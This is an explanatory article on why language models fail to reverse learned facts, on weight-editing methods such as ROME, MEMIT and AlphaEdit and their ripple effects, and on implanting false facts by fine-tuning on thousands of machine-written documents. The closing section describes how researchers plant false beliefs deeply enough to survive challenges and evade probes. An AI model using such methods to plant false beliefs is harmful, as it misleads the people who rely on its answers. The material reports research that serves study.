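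Jeon and colleagues prove that training has this effect in a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. When the model learns to predict B from a text that contains A but not B, training changes the weights that handle A as an input. It leaves the weights that handle B as an input unchanged, because they don't affect the error. In the simplest case, a two-word text, the probability of B given A approaches 1, while the probability of A given B stays at one divided by the number of words in the vocabulary, the same as guessing at random.

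*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for texts that also contain a relation, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Suppose a one-layer model learns many such facts and then has to name Bob's wife. The margin is the score the model gives Alice minus the score it gives any other wife. After training on the forward facts alone, the margin is exactly zero, as in the small memory, so all the wives are tied.

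### Adding facts that carry no information

Ma and colleagues then show that training can break the tie without any reversed facts. They add statements that connect each person to themselves, such as "the name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom.

They can still help because training tends towards simple solutions. In the table below, each column is a name in the question and each row is a name in the answer. Training requires the three 1s, which link Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, and Bob to Bob. No training example determines x, the link from Bob to Alice.

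| | Question has Alice | Question has Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer is Bob | 1 | 1 |

For the network in the proof, gradual training leads to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. The nuclear norm of this table is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0. It is 2, the lowest possible value, when x = 1, so training fills in the missing link. Without the identity facts, training would require only the 1 at the lower left, and the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm would have x = 0.

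When the question contains Bob, the table leaves Alice and Bob tied, so the relation word must determine the answer. It can do so in the proof because Ma and colleagues represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The proof therefore depends partly on the assumption that the model already knows the two relations are inverses, which is reasonable for a model with ordinary training.

In practice, the effect depended on how the training data was written. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. With forward facts alone, it never named the wife correctly. Adding the plain identity statements didn't help, and the model increasingly answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Reversal accuracy reached about 50 percent when the data instead included statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times.

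The training text never included a question about Bob with Alice as the answer, so the model did infer something new. But accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100 percent when each name was a number that formed a single token, and about 10 percent for names of three tokens. It also fell from 55 to 12 percent when Ma and colleagues halved weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights.

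### Order, meaning and concepts

A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it has never learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Alternatively, it might understand the relation and be unable to recall the fact in the other order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. After a model has read "A is the father of B", they can ask it two kinds of question:

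| Question | Right answer | Needs the inverse relation? | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | As in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Reversed |

Under the best training conditions, the models answered questions like the first one correctly more than 95 percent of the time, but they did far worse when the names were reversed. Not knowing the meaning of "son" would not explain this gap, because it would have made the first question the harder one. The same gap appeared for "friend", which has no separate inverse to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

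When trained on 10,000 families, the models could also apply the inverse relation to new names, completing "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly for 95 percent of them. These results suggest that a poor grasp of relations doesn't explain why the models fail to recall facts in reverse. However, Zhu and colleagues used only a few sentence templates and mostly one training run per setting, so their percentages may not hold for models trained on ordinary text.

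Wang and Sun (2025) suggest a deeper cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*. A person who reads that Paris hosted the Olympics and that it was the centre of the French Revolution connects both facts to one city. Wang and Sun conjecture that a transformer doesn't reliably connect a name it reads, which its lower layers process, with the same name when it is about to write it, which its upper layers handle. They also argue that learning about one person interferes with learning about another who has a similar name, because an update meant for one partly changes the model's representation of the other.

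To test this, they gave each person and each relation its own single symbol. They trained models on both directions of many facts but only one direction of the test facts. With ordinary next-token training, the models could now reverse the test facts. With 50,000 people to learn the rule from, the models scored about 0.95 on a measure that gives 1 for ranking the right answer first, one half for ranking it second, and so on. Accuracy fell to 0.0 percent when each person instead had a two-token name, like a first and last name, and shared each token with others.

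Ma and colleagues' results on longer names support the same conclusion. Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next concept instead of the next token, and it could reverse facts. It performed worse when they added layers or made more people share a name, as the interference account predicts. They had to specify where each concept begins and ends, so the design is not yet a practical remedy.

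Wang and Sun's account is largely compatible with the one that attributes the failure to next-token training, though they present it as an alternative. Zhu and colleagues show that the order of the names determines when recall fails. Binding may explain why seeing thousands of other facts in both orders doesn't teach a model to reverse a new one.

### Guessing a name and checking it

A model that can write before answering can get around this problem by thinking of a name, recalling the description that goes with it, and checking whether it matches the one in the question. Each check recalls a fact in the direction the model learned it. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first taught it facts about 120 invented people and had it practise producing the names without a description,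 so that it could think of them when needed. They then gave it examples of useful reasoning and rewarded it for correct answers.

When asked about a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through many of the people it had learned about, such as an architect and a novelist, and rejected those whose descriptions did not fit. Searching this way, it did much better than the model without written reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts at each question. But it still did far worse than the same model with the facts in its context. It sometimes misjudged whether a description matched, and it could not check names it never thought of. Searching 120 names is also much easier than searching everyone mentioned on the internet, although there are at least some obvious guesses for a celebrity's parent.

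Written reasoning helped much more when the model could work out the answer indirectly from other facts it had learned. On some questions that required combining two facts, written reasoning worked about as well as putting all the facts in context.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results do not show how those models would do on the same test. Asking one of them about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would not settle this, because *The Reversal Curse* made that example famous and the reversed fact has since appeared in many texts. Models that can search the web may avoid the problem in practice, because a search puts the fact into the context.

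### Training in both directions

The most direct remedy is to train on the reversed fact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this mechanically in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They use every training passage twice, once as written and once backwards, but keep the words of each name in order. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, since most facts are rare and many will still appear in only one order.

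Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents in context, where it reverses facts easily, asked it to write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. On questions about the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning to about the level reached with the documents in context. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which kinds of inference the model should write out. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the extra data did not measurably help with a second set of facts that had not been expanded in this way.

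Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. In masked training, the model fills in blanked-out words using the words on both sides. If the text is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it may have to predict the film from the name or the name from the film. In the small memory, this corresponds to adding both b·aᵀ and a·bᵀ. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, a next-token model, with GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks. After training on facts with the name first, GLM reversed about 80 percent of them and Llama reversed none. Modified fine-tuning that let Llama use words on both sides raised its score by about 70 points.

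Masked diffusion models extend masked training to whole texts. They start with all blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and three next-token models on facts stated in one direction. The table shows how often each model answered correctly when asked in the other direction. The last column covers T-REx, a collection of general facts.

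| Model | Type | Trained on parent → child | Trained on child → parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Jeon and colleagues included Qwen3.5 to see whether a model built for reasoning would avoid the problem. But they limited its answers to 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room to guess and check, so the test covers only direct answers.

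They also point out that masked training doesn't obviously explain the diffusion models' success. Filling in "[blank] is B" teaches a model to predict A when B is on the right. The reverse question, "B is [blank]", has B on the left, and learning one need not help with the other. In their explanation, B's contribution to the score of A is a product, α × Y, where α is the attention weight from the blank to B and Y is how strongly B suggests A. In most recent models, position affects α but not Y, so what the model learns about Y from one order is available in the other.

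To check this, they trained one-layer masked models on a single order and varied only how the models represent position. With a method that mixes position into the stored content, accuracy on the reversed order was 11.5 percent for texts of ten tokens. With rotary encoding, the method most current models use, it was 43.1 percent. It reached 99.8 percent with a simpler method in which position only adds a fixed amount to the attention score. A comparable next-token model scored zero. The experiment supports the explanation for small models, but the analysis does not cover how a model learns which relations have inverses, or when it might reverse facts it shouldn't.

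### One fact or two entries

A model that answers correctly in both directions may still store the two directions as separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates this by comparing next-token training with two forms of masked training. The first is ordinary masked training, tested mostly on BERT, a 2018 Google model. The second adapts masking to a next-token model, mostly Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. Each training example is a sentence with blanks followed by the full sentence, so predicting the full sentence requires filling in the blanks.

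Each dataset presented most facts in both directions, and the models were tested on facts they had seen in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near 0 percent on every dataset. Those trained with masked methods did much better, though by widely varying amounts.

| Dataset | Masked training | Masked copy, then next-token prediction | Either method, when the source is never blanked out |
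|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns of results don't show that one method is better than the other, because the two columns come from very different models on the last two datasets.

The most informative result is in the last column, where Coda-Forno and colleagues blanked out other parts of the training sentence but never the source, which is the item that comes first and so the answer to the reverse question. Reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. Seeing the text on both sides of a blank was therefore not enough for the model to answer reverse questions. It also had to be trained to predict the source from the rest of the sentence, which is very close to training on the reverse question itself.

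The near-zero score for next-token training on artificial symbols is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's success with symbols. Coda-Forno and colleagues used only 1,000 entities, though they included all but 200 of 20,000 facts in both directions. Wang and Sun's smallest successful experiment had 2,500 entities to learn the rule from, and they trained for 3 million steps. The amount of data or training may explain the difference, but neither experiment shows this.

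Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the models' internal activity at the moment of answering. If a model stored one fact that it could use both ways, its activity for "A > B" and "B < A" should be more alike than for two unrelated facts. For both masked methods, activity for the two directions was far apart. Some distance is to be expected, since one question calls for B and the other for A, but they also found no consistent shift in activity from a fact to its reverse. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the difference in activity between two facts, whether the second was the reverse of the first or some other fact. For the Gemma-style training, it could not distinguish the reverse of a fact from an unrelated one. For ordinary masked training, it confused the reverse mainly with other facts about the same source.

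They conclude that the models probably learned each direction as a separate entry. The classifier can detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated connection. If the conclusion is right, these remedies make models more coherent only while the two entries happen to agree, since nothing keeps them in agreement when one changes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such a case from research on model editing, in which changing the weights can replace the answer in one direction and leave the old answer in the other.

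## Changing one fact and checking what follows from it

A knowledge edit is a change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact. Developers want such edits because retraining a large model whenever a fact changes would cost too much. Edits are also a good test of global coherence, because researchers know exactly which belief they changed and can check whether the beliefs that depend on it changed too. They call these further changes the ripple effect of the edit.

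Suppose a model has learned that Alice's father is Tom, her mother is Rose and her brother is Max. It has also learned that David's wife is Mary, his son is Sam and his father is George. A researcher then edits the model to change Alice's father to David.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who are David's children? | Sam | Sam and Alice |
| Who is the father of Alice's father? | Tom's father | George |
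| Who are Alice's siblings? | Max | Sam, at least as a half-brother, and perhaps Max |
| Who is Alice's mother? | Rose | Rose or Mary |
| When was Alice born? | Her birthday | The same |

The first two answers follow from the new fact and what the model already knows about David. The new fact also calls the mother's identity into question but doesn't settle it, because David may have had Alice with Rose before he married Mary. The edit itself contains only the new father.

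### Writing one fact into the weights

Many later editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then scrambled the model's representation of the name, so that it tended to lose the answer, and restored its normal internal activity one piece at a time. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single piece, in a middle layer at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

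Most of that effect came from one component of the layer, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory like the small matrix in the previous section. Its input is a key k, computed mainly from the subject's name. Its output is a value Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Run the name through the model after about 50 short random texts and average the resulting keys. Call the average k\*.
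2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the old output. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

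Here C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying W′ by some other key k shows what the edit does to the rest of the memory:

W′k = Wk + f × (v\* − Wk\*), where f = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For the edited key, f is 1 and the output is v\*. For a key that doesn't overlap with it, f is 0 and the output stays the same. Any other key receives a fraction of the same push towards Paris. Dividing by C discounts overlap in directions that most keys share. For example, suppose k\* is (1, 1) and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number tends to be large in ordinary keys. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k\* only in that common direction. Its f would be 1/2 without C, but with C it is 0.01/1.01, or about 1 percent.

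In the family example, David's key should overlap very little with Alice's, so the model will still leave Alice out when it lists David's children. Alice's name produces roughly the same key whatever the question asks, so the model also retrieves the new value when asked about her mother or her birthday. But the search chose that value only to produce "David", not to make the model answer "Mary" instead of "Rose" or to keep the birthday correct. The other answers about Alice may stay the same or change to something wrong.

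ROME works well on the narrow task of changing one fact. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when Meng and colleagues reworded the prompt. The model gave similar subjects their own answers 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before any edit. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model made up a claim that fit the new belief, writing that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They also note that changing the reverse of a fact takes a second edit.

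Two successors extend the method. MEMIT (2023) solves for one update that fits many new facts at once and spreads it over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) adds a guard for old knowledge, which Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, set out in detail. AlphaEdit collects the keys of a large body of existing knowledge in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P keeps only these directions, so PK₀ is close to zero. The update Δ then minimises

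‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where K holds the keys of the new facts, R the changes they need, and Kₚ the keys from earlier edits. The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. Because the weights change by ΔP, the old keys still produce almost exactly their old values. The guard works on keys alone, however. It cannot distinguish an old fact that should stay from one that the edit has just made false.

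AlphaEdit's protection of other facts is also incomplete after many edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer 97.3 percent of the time but kept only 31.0 percent of its answers about similar subjects. Park and colleagues removed from each key the part that many names share. This change alone raised preservation to 74.7 percent, which is good evidence that overlapping keys cause edits to alter answers about similar subjects. It also cut success on reworded prompts from 88.7 to 77.9 percent.

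### RippleEdits and chained questions

Early tests of knowledge editing checked the new fact, some paraphrases of it and a few unrelated facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tested what follows from the new fact. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, uses 2,000 recently recorded facts and 2,000 false ones as edits, and half of the false ones are about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions on average, grouped under six criteria. The table illustrates these criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

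| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Composition I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
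| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model could already answer, but ROME, MEMIT and the older method MEND still averaged only 38 to 66 percent accuracy across models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Consequences were harder to update for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

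In a sample of failures, the models repeated their old answers in a minority of cases. After ROME edits, the first LLaMA model repeated the old answer in 20.5 percent of the failures, avoided answering in 45 percent (for example, by writing "unknown"), and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. An edit can therefore disrupt related beliefs without correcting them.

MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published the same year, uses longer chains of questions. If an edit moves Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the country where he plays should change from France to the United States, and that country's capital from Paris to Washington. MQuAKE's chains have two, three or four steps. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that accuracy after an edit falls as the number of steps rises. We should expect some decline even without an edit, because a model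 that gets each step right 80 percent of the time, independently, completes two steps 64 percent of the time and four steps 41 percent of the time.

### Newer editors on the same test

Park and colleagues ran RippleEdits again in September 2025, on 100 single edits about popular subjects. Their own method, SUIT, narrows both the key and the new value to the parts that matter for the edit.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
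|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Composition I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Composition II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

They give no model name with these scores. Their main experiments use Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B.

AlphaEdit's perfect score for preservation covers only other answers to the same question, such as Prince's existing siblings. Popular subjects have about one such question for every two edits, so the score is based on at most about 50 questions. AlphaEdit preserved other facts about the edited subject only 59.7 percent of the time, so it did not leave unrelated knowledge intact.

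The zeros for the second kind of composition may occur because the questions don't name the edited subject. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the edited key may not appear where the edit would act on it in the model. But ROME and MEMIT averaged 38 to 39 percent on this criterion with GPT-2 in 2023, so zero isn't inevitable, and details of the setup may have contributed.

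The low scores for logical generalisation are easier to trust because another group found almost the same numbers. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 18.6 percent for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact scored 19.2 percent, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, scored 23.7 percent. The failure therefore isn't limited to methods like MEMIT that treat a layer as a table of keys and values.

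Missing knowledge isn't the main cause either. A model that has no information about David's father cannot name Alice's new grandfather, however well it reasons. But when Dong and colleagues removed questions whose intermediate facts the model could not supply, an improved version of MEMIT still scored only 19.5 percent.

### Which consequences change

Some consequences do update, and Qin, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to predict which in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). They used gradients. The gradient of a fact is a list with one number per weight, giving how strongly a small increase in that weight would raise the log probability of the fact. Call the gradients of two facts g₁ and g₂. A small training step of size ε on the first fact changes the log probability of the second by about

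ε (g₁ · g₂) = ε ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ cos θ,

where cos θ is the similarity of the two gradients. If it is close to 1, learning the first fact also teaches the second. If it is 0, the second fact stays where it was, and if it is negative, the second becomes less probable. Qin and colleagues found that this similarity, measured between an edited fact and a related one, correlates with how well the ripple effect reaches the related fact.

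Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found similar results on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They sorted edits into three groups by gradient similarity. For most of the five editing methods, related facts updated more often in the groups with higher similarity. Similarity was less strongly linked to damage to facts that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues call these patterns correlational because they did not vary the similarity themselves.

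Gradient similarity depends on how a model stores two facts, which need not reflect how they are logically related. The reversal curse is the extreme case. In the simplest one-layer model of the previous section, the gradients of "A is B" and "B is A" have zero similarity, so editing one leaves the other unchanged.

### When the right answer is undetermined

Scoring a model on RippleEdits requires knowing what should follow from each edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unknown. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and philosophers don't agree on how to decide which possibility is closest to the actual world. Even a modest edit can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing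 Street, they could live in many other places. The consequences of drastic edits are even harder to determine. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock.

Part of the problem is that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source and no explanation of how the tower got there. A person who heard this would want to know who said it, and might reasonably refuse to believe it. The right response also depends on what else a person believes, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same fact. Many consequences are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts could disagree about how much.

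RippleEdits itself contains an example of the problem. Cohen and colleagues list Prince's mother among the facts that should stay the same when an edit makes Carminowe his sibling. But one of their rules for generating questions gives a person the same mother as their sibling, and applied to Prince, it would replace his mother with Carminowe's. Both treatments are defensible, because the edit could mean either that Carminowe belongs to Prince's family or that Prince belongs to Carminowe's.

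The objection is much weaker against the other criteria. Whatever the background story, a model that gives Prince a new sibling should also say that Prince Roger Nelson has one, and a model that accepts David as Alice's father should include her among his children. Undetermined consequences may lower the scores somewhat, but they don't make failures of this kind reasonable.

To get a setting with exact right answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Some properties in it depend on others. Where people studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. The researchers trained a small model, with 83 million weights, from scratch on statements about this world, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts. They also gave the statements to a Bayesian reasoner, a program that counts them and applies the rules of probability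 exactly. It works out an occupation by adding up over schools:

P(architect) = Σ P(architect | school) × P(school).

Suppose 90 percent of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 10 percent of another's. If a reasoner is 95 percent sure that Arthur Green attended the first school and otherwise thinks he attended the second, the probability that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If strong evidence then makes the reasoner 95 percent sure that he attended the second school instead, the probability falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

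Hase and colleagues edited the model with a rank-one form of LoRA, and it gave the new answer to the edited question every time. When an edit also changed the Bayesian reasoner's answer to a dependent question, the model's answer matched the reasoner's new one only 1 percent of the time. The average gap between their probabilities grew from 0.34 before the edit to 0.59 after. In one case the model treated as true the sentence saying that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University, but not the same sentence with "is true" added.

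Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Before any edit, theirs was already poor at logic and gave inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation. The formula also describes an unusual reasoner, one that infers a person's occupation only from where they studied, because that is how the artificial world works. In ordinary life, learning that a well-known film producer had attended a different university would hardly change anyone's mind about her job. The 1 percent figure therefore shows that the model didn't use the link between school and occupation when it learned a new school, but not that its answers were unreasonable given everything it had read about the person.

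### Editing the consequences as well

If editing one fact in a model doesn't update the facts that follow from it, a program can work out those facts and edit them too. Dong and colleagues do this in ChainEdit, published in July 2025. They search Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two people or places as a single relation does. For example, a person's mother is often their father's spouse. The search produces 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model then judges whether each is generally true. Only a small fraction pass.

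When the edit changes Alice's father to David, ChainEdit finds the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse and prompts the model to complete "The spouse of David is". The model outputs "Mary". ChainEdit then writes both facts into the weights together, that David is Alice's father and that Mary is her mother.

With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. It also lowered the success rate of the original edits from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT works less well when several new facts share a subject. A corrected version of MEMIT reached 61.5 percent on logical generalisation and 98.2 percent on the original edits. Composition barely improved with standard MEMIT, from 34.3 to 37.4 percent.

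ChainEdit makes the model's answers more coherent but doesn't make the model better at drawing consequences. It stores each consequence as a separate fact, so a later edit to Alice's father would leave Mary in place as the mother unless the program ran again. Dong and colleagues also took the relations they found rules for from RippleEdits, which helps ChainEdit on that test. And the rule that a father's wife is the child's mother goes beyond what the edit established, and would be wrong for any child whose father has remarried.

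Dong and colleagues recognise a similar ambiguity for siblings. If Alice becomes Carol's sister, either Alice's father changes to Carol's or Carol's father changes to Alice's. ChainEdit can record both options, but a user or another program has to choose between them. The number of extra edits could also grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

Huang and colleagues add a further step in their paper of June 2026. They gather the facts that should change with an edit and the facts that should not, and choose all the new values together before touching the weights. Planning them separately can fail because one matrix has to serve every key. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values are 1 apart, the matrix must stretch that difference tenfold, which is likely to disturb other facts with similar keys. Their method minimises

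Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first term pushes each new value vᵢ toward producing its intended answer oᵢ. The second keeps each change small, especially when dᵢ is large, meaning that the key closely resembles that of a fact to be preserved. The third pulls two values together when sᵢⱼ is large, meaning that their keys are close. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. If the values still don't produce the intended answers, the program does not make the edit. Otherwise it writes the values with AlphaEdit's update.

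On Llama 3 8B, joint planning scored 72.1 percent on logical generalisation, against 63.1 for the best of nine other methods. It also preserved other facts about the subject better, at 72.4 percent against 58.7. Its edits succeeded slightly less often, 96.2 percent of the time against 99.2 for AlphaEdit. The program refused 3.7 percent of the edits, but Huang and colleagues counted those in every score. With refusals switched off, logical generalisation was 66.4 percent, still above the best other method, so refusing edits doesn't account for the whole advantage.

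AlphaEdit scored 60.5 percent on logical generalisation in this comparison, nearly three times its score in Park and colleagues' table. Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit as well as the original one, which probably explains most of the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. In a separate check on GPT-J, where five editing methods were given only the original fact, an average of 63 percent of related facts updated. Huang and colleagues assembled these related facts themselves, so results depend heavily on which consequences a test includes.

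Joint planning assumes that someone has already correctly sorted the surrounding facts into those that should change and those that shouldn't. In an audit of 200 RippleEdits cases, 92.5 percent of the sets of facts had no errors or conflicts among the facts checked. Huang and colleagues suggest leaving some consequences out of the edit and testing on those, as a stricter test of whether a change spreads by itself.

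### Stating the new fact in the context

The simplest alternative is to state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues began each question with a sentence like "Imagine that David would have been the father of Alice". On popular subjects, LLaMA 7B scored 57.2 percent for logical generalisation with this method, compared with 22.0 percent with ROME. For preserving other facts about the subject, it scored 78.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent with ROME. Averaged over all the data, stating the fact scored 29 points higher than ROME on this model and more than 10 points higher on the larger GPT-NeoX.

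GPT-3, by far the largest model in the test, scored only 31.0 percent on logical generalisation for popular subjects when the new fact was in its context. It often declined to answer, which counts as a failure here but is sometimes sensible when the answer is undetermined. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models use a fact in context.

Dong and colleagues combined the two approaches by editing the new fact into the weights and putting the other facts that a question required into the prompt. Without ChainEdit's extra edits, accuracy on composition rose from 33.2 to 68.4 percent, while logical generalisation rose only from 19.3 to 33.1. The gain on composition may come partly from copying, because if the prompt says that Carminowe was a knight, a model asked for the profession of Prince's sibling can find the answer there without using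 the edit.

A fact stated in the context lasts only as long as the conversation, but it can come with details that a bare edit lacks. "Mary and David adopted Alice last year" implies both that Mary is now Alice's mother and that David's family had no connection with her birth. Researchers can also put such detail into the weights by training a model on many documents that describe the new fact and its circumstances.

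## How a fact taught by further training spreads

Direct edits to a model's weights can replace a single fact, but they often leave the model's answers about its consequences unchanged. Training on new text usually changes many more weights, and the new fact can spread further. It may change the model's answers about things that depend on it, as coherence requires. It may also appear in answers where it is irrelevant, or change how the model treats people. Researchers mostly study this by implanting false facts, because the model is unlikely to have learned them earlier in training.

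### Thousands of documents about one fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To implant it, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the fact is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and wrote and revised 40,000 such documents for about $80. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

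The description can specify consequences that a bare edit leaves open. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same.

A model that repeats the new fact when asked about it may not use it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact resembles the model's ordinary knowledge. They use three criteria:

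- **Generality.** The model should use the fact in tasks that never mention it. If it believes in hotter cakes, it should set 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for extra wear when it estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining ovens.
- **Robustness.** The belief should survive challenges. In one test, the prompt tells the model that its training included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, the model looks for errors in a text that asserts the fact, or debates for four turns with another model that points out contradictions.
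- **Internal representation.** The model's internal activity should be similar for the implanted fact and for facts it already knew. To check this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity and sorts statements into true and false.

They implanted 24 facts, which they sorted by how plausible the facts were to begin with.

| Kind of fact | Example | Does the belief survive challenges? | Can a strict probe tell it from real knowledge? |
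|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often not | Yes |

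The first row is the weakest evidence that training can override a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version often seemed likely to the model before any training.

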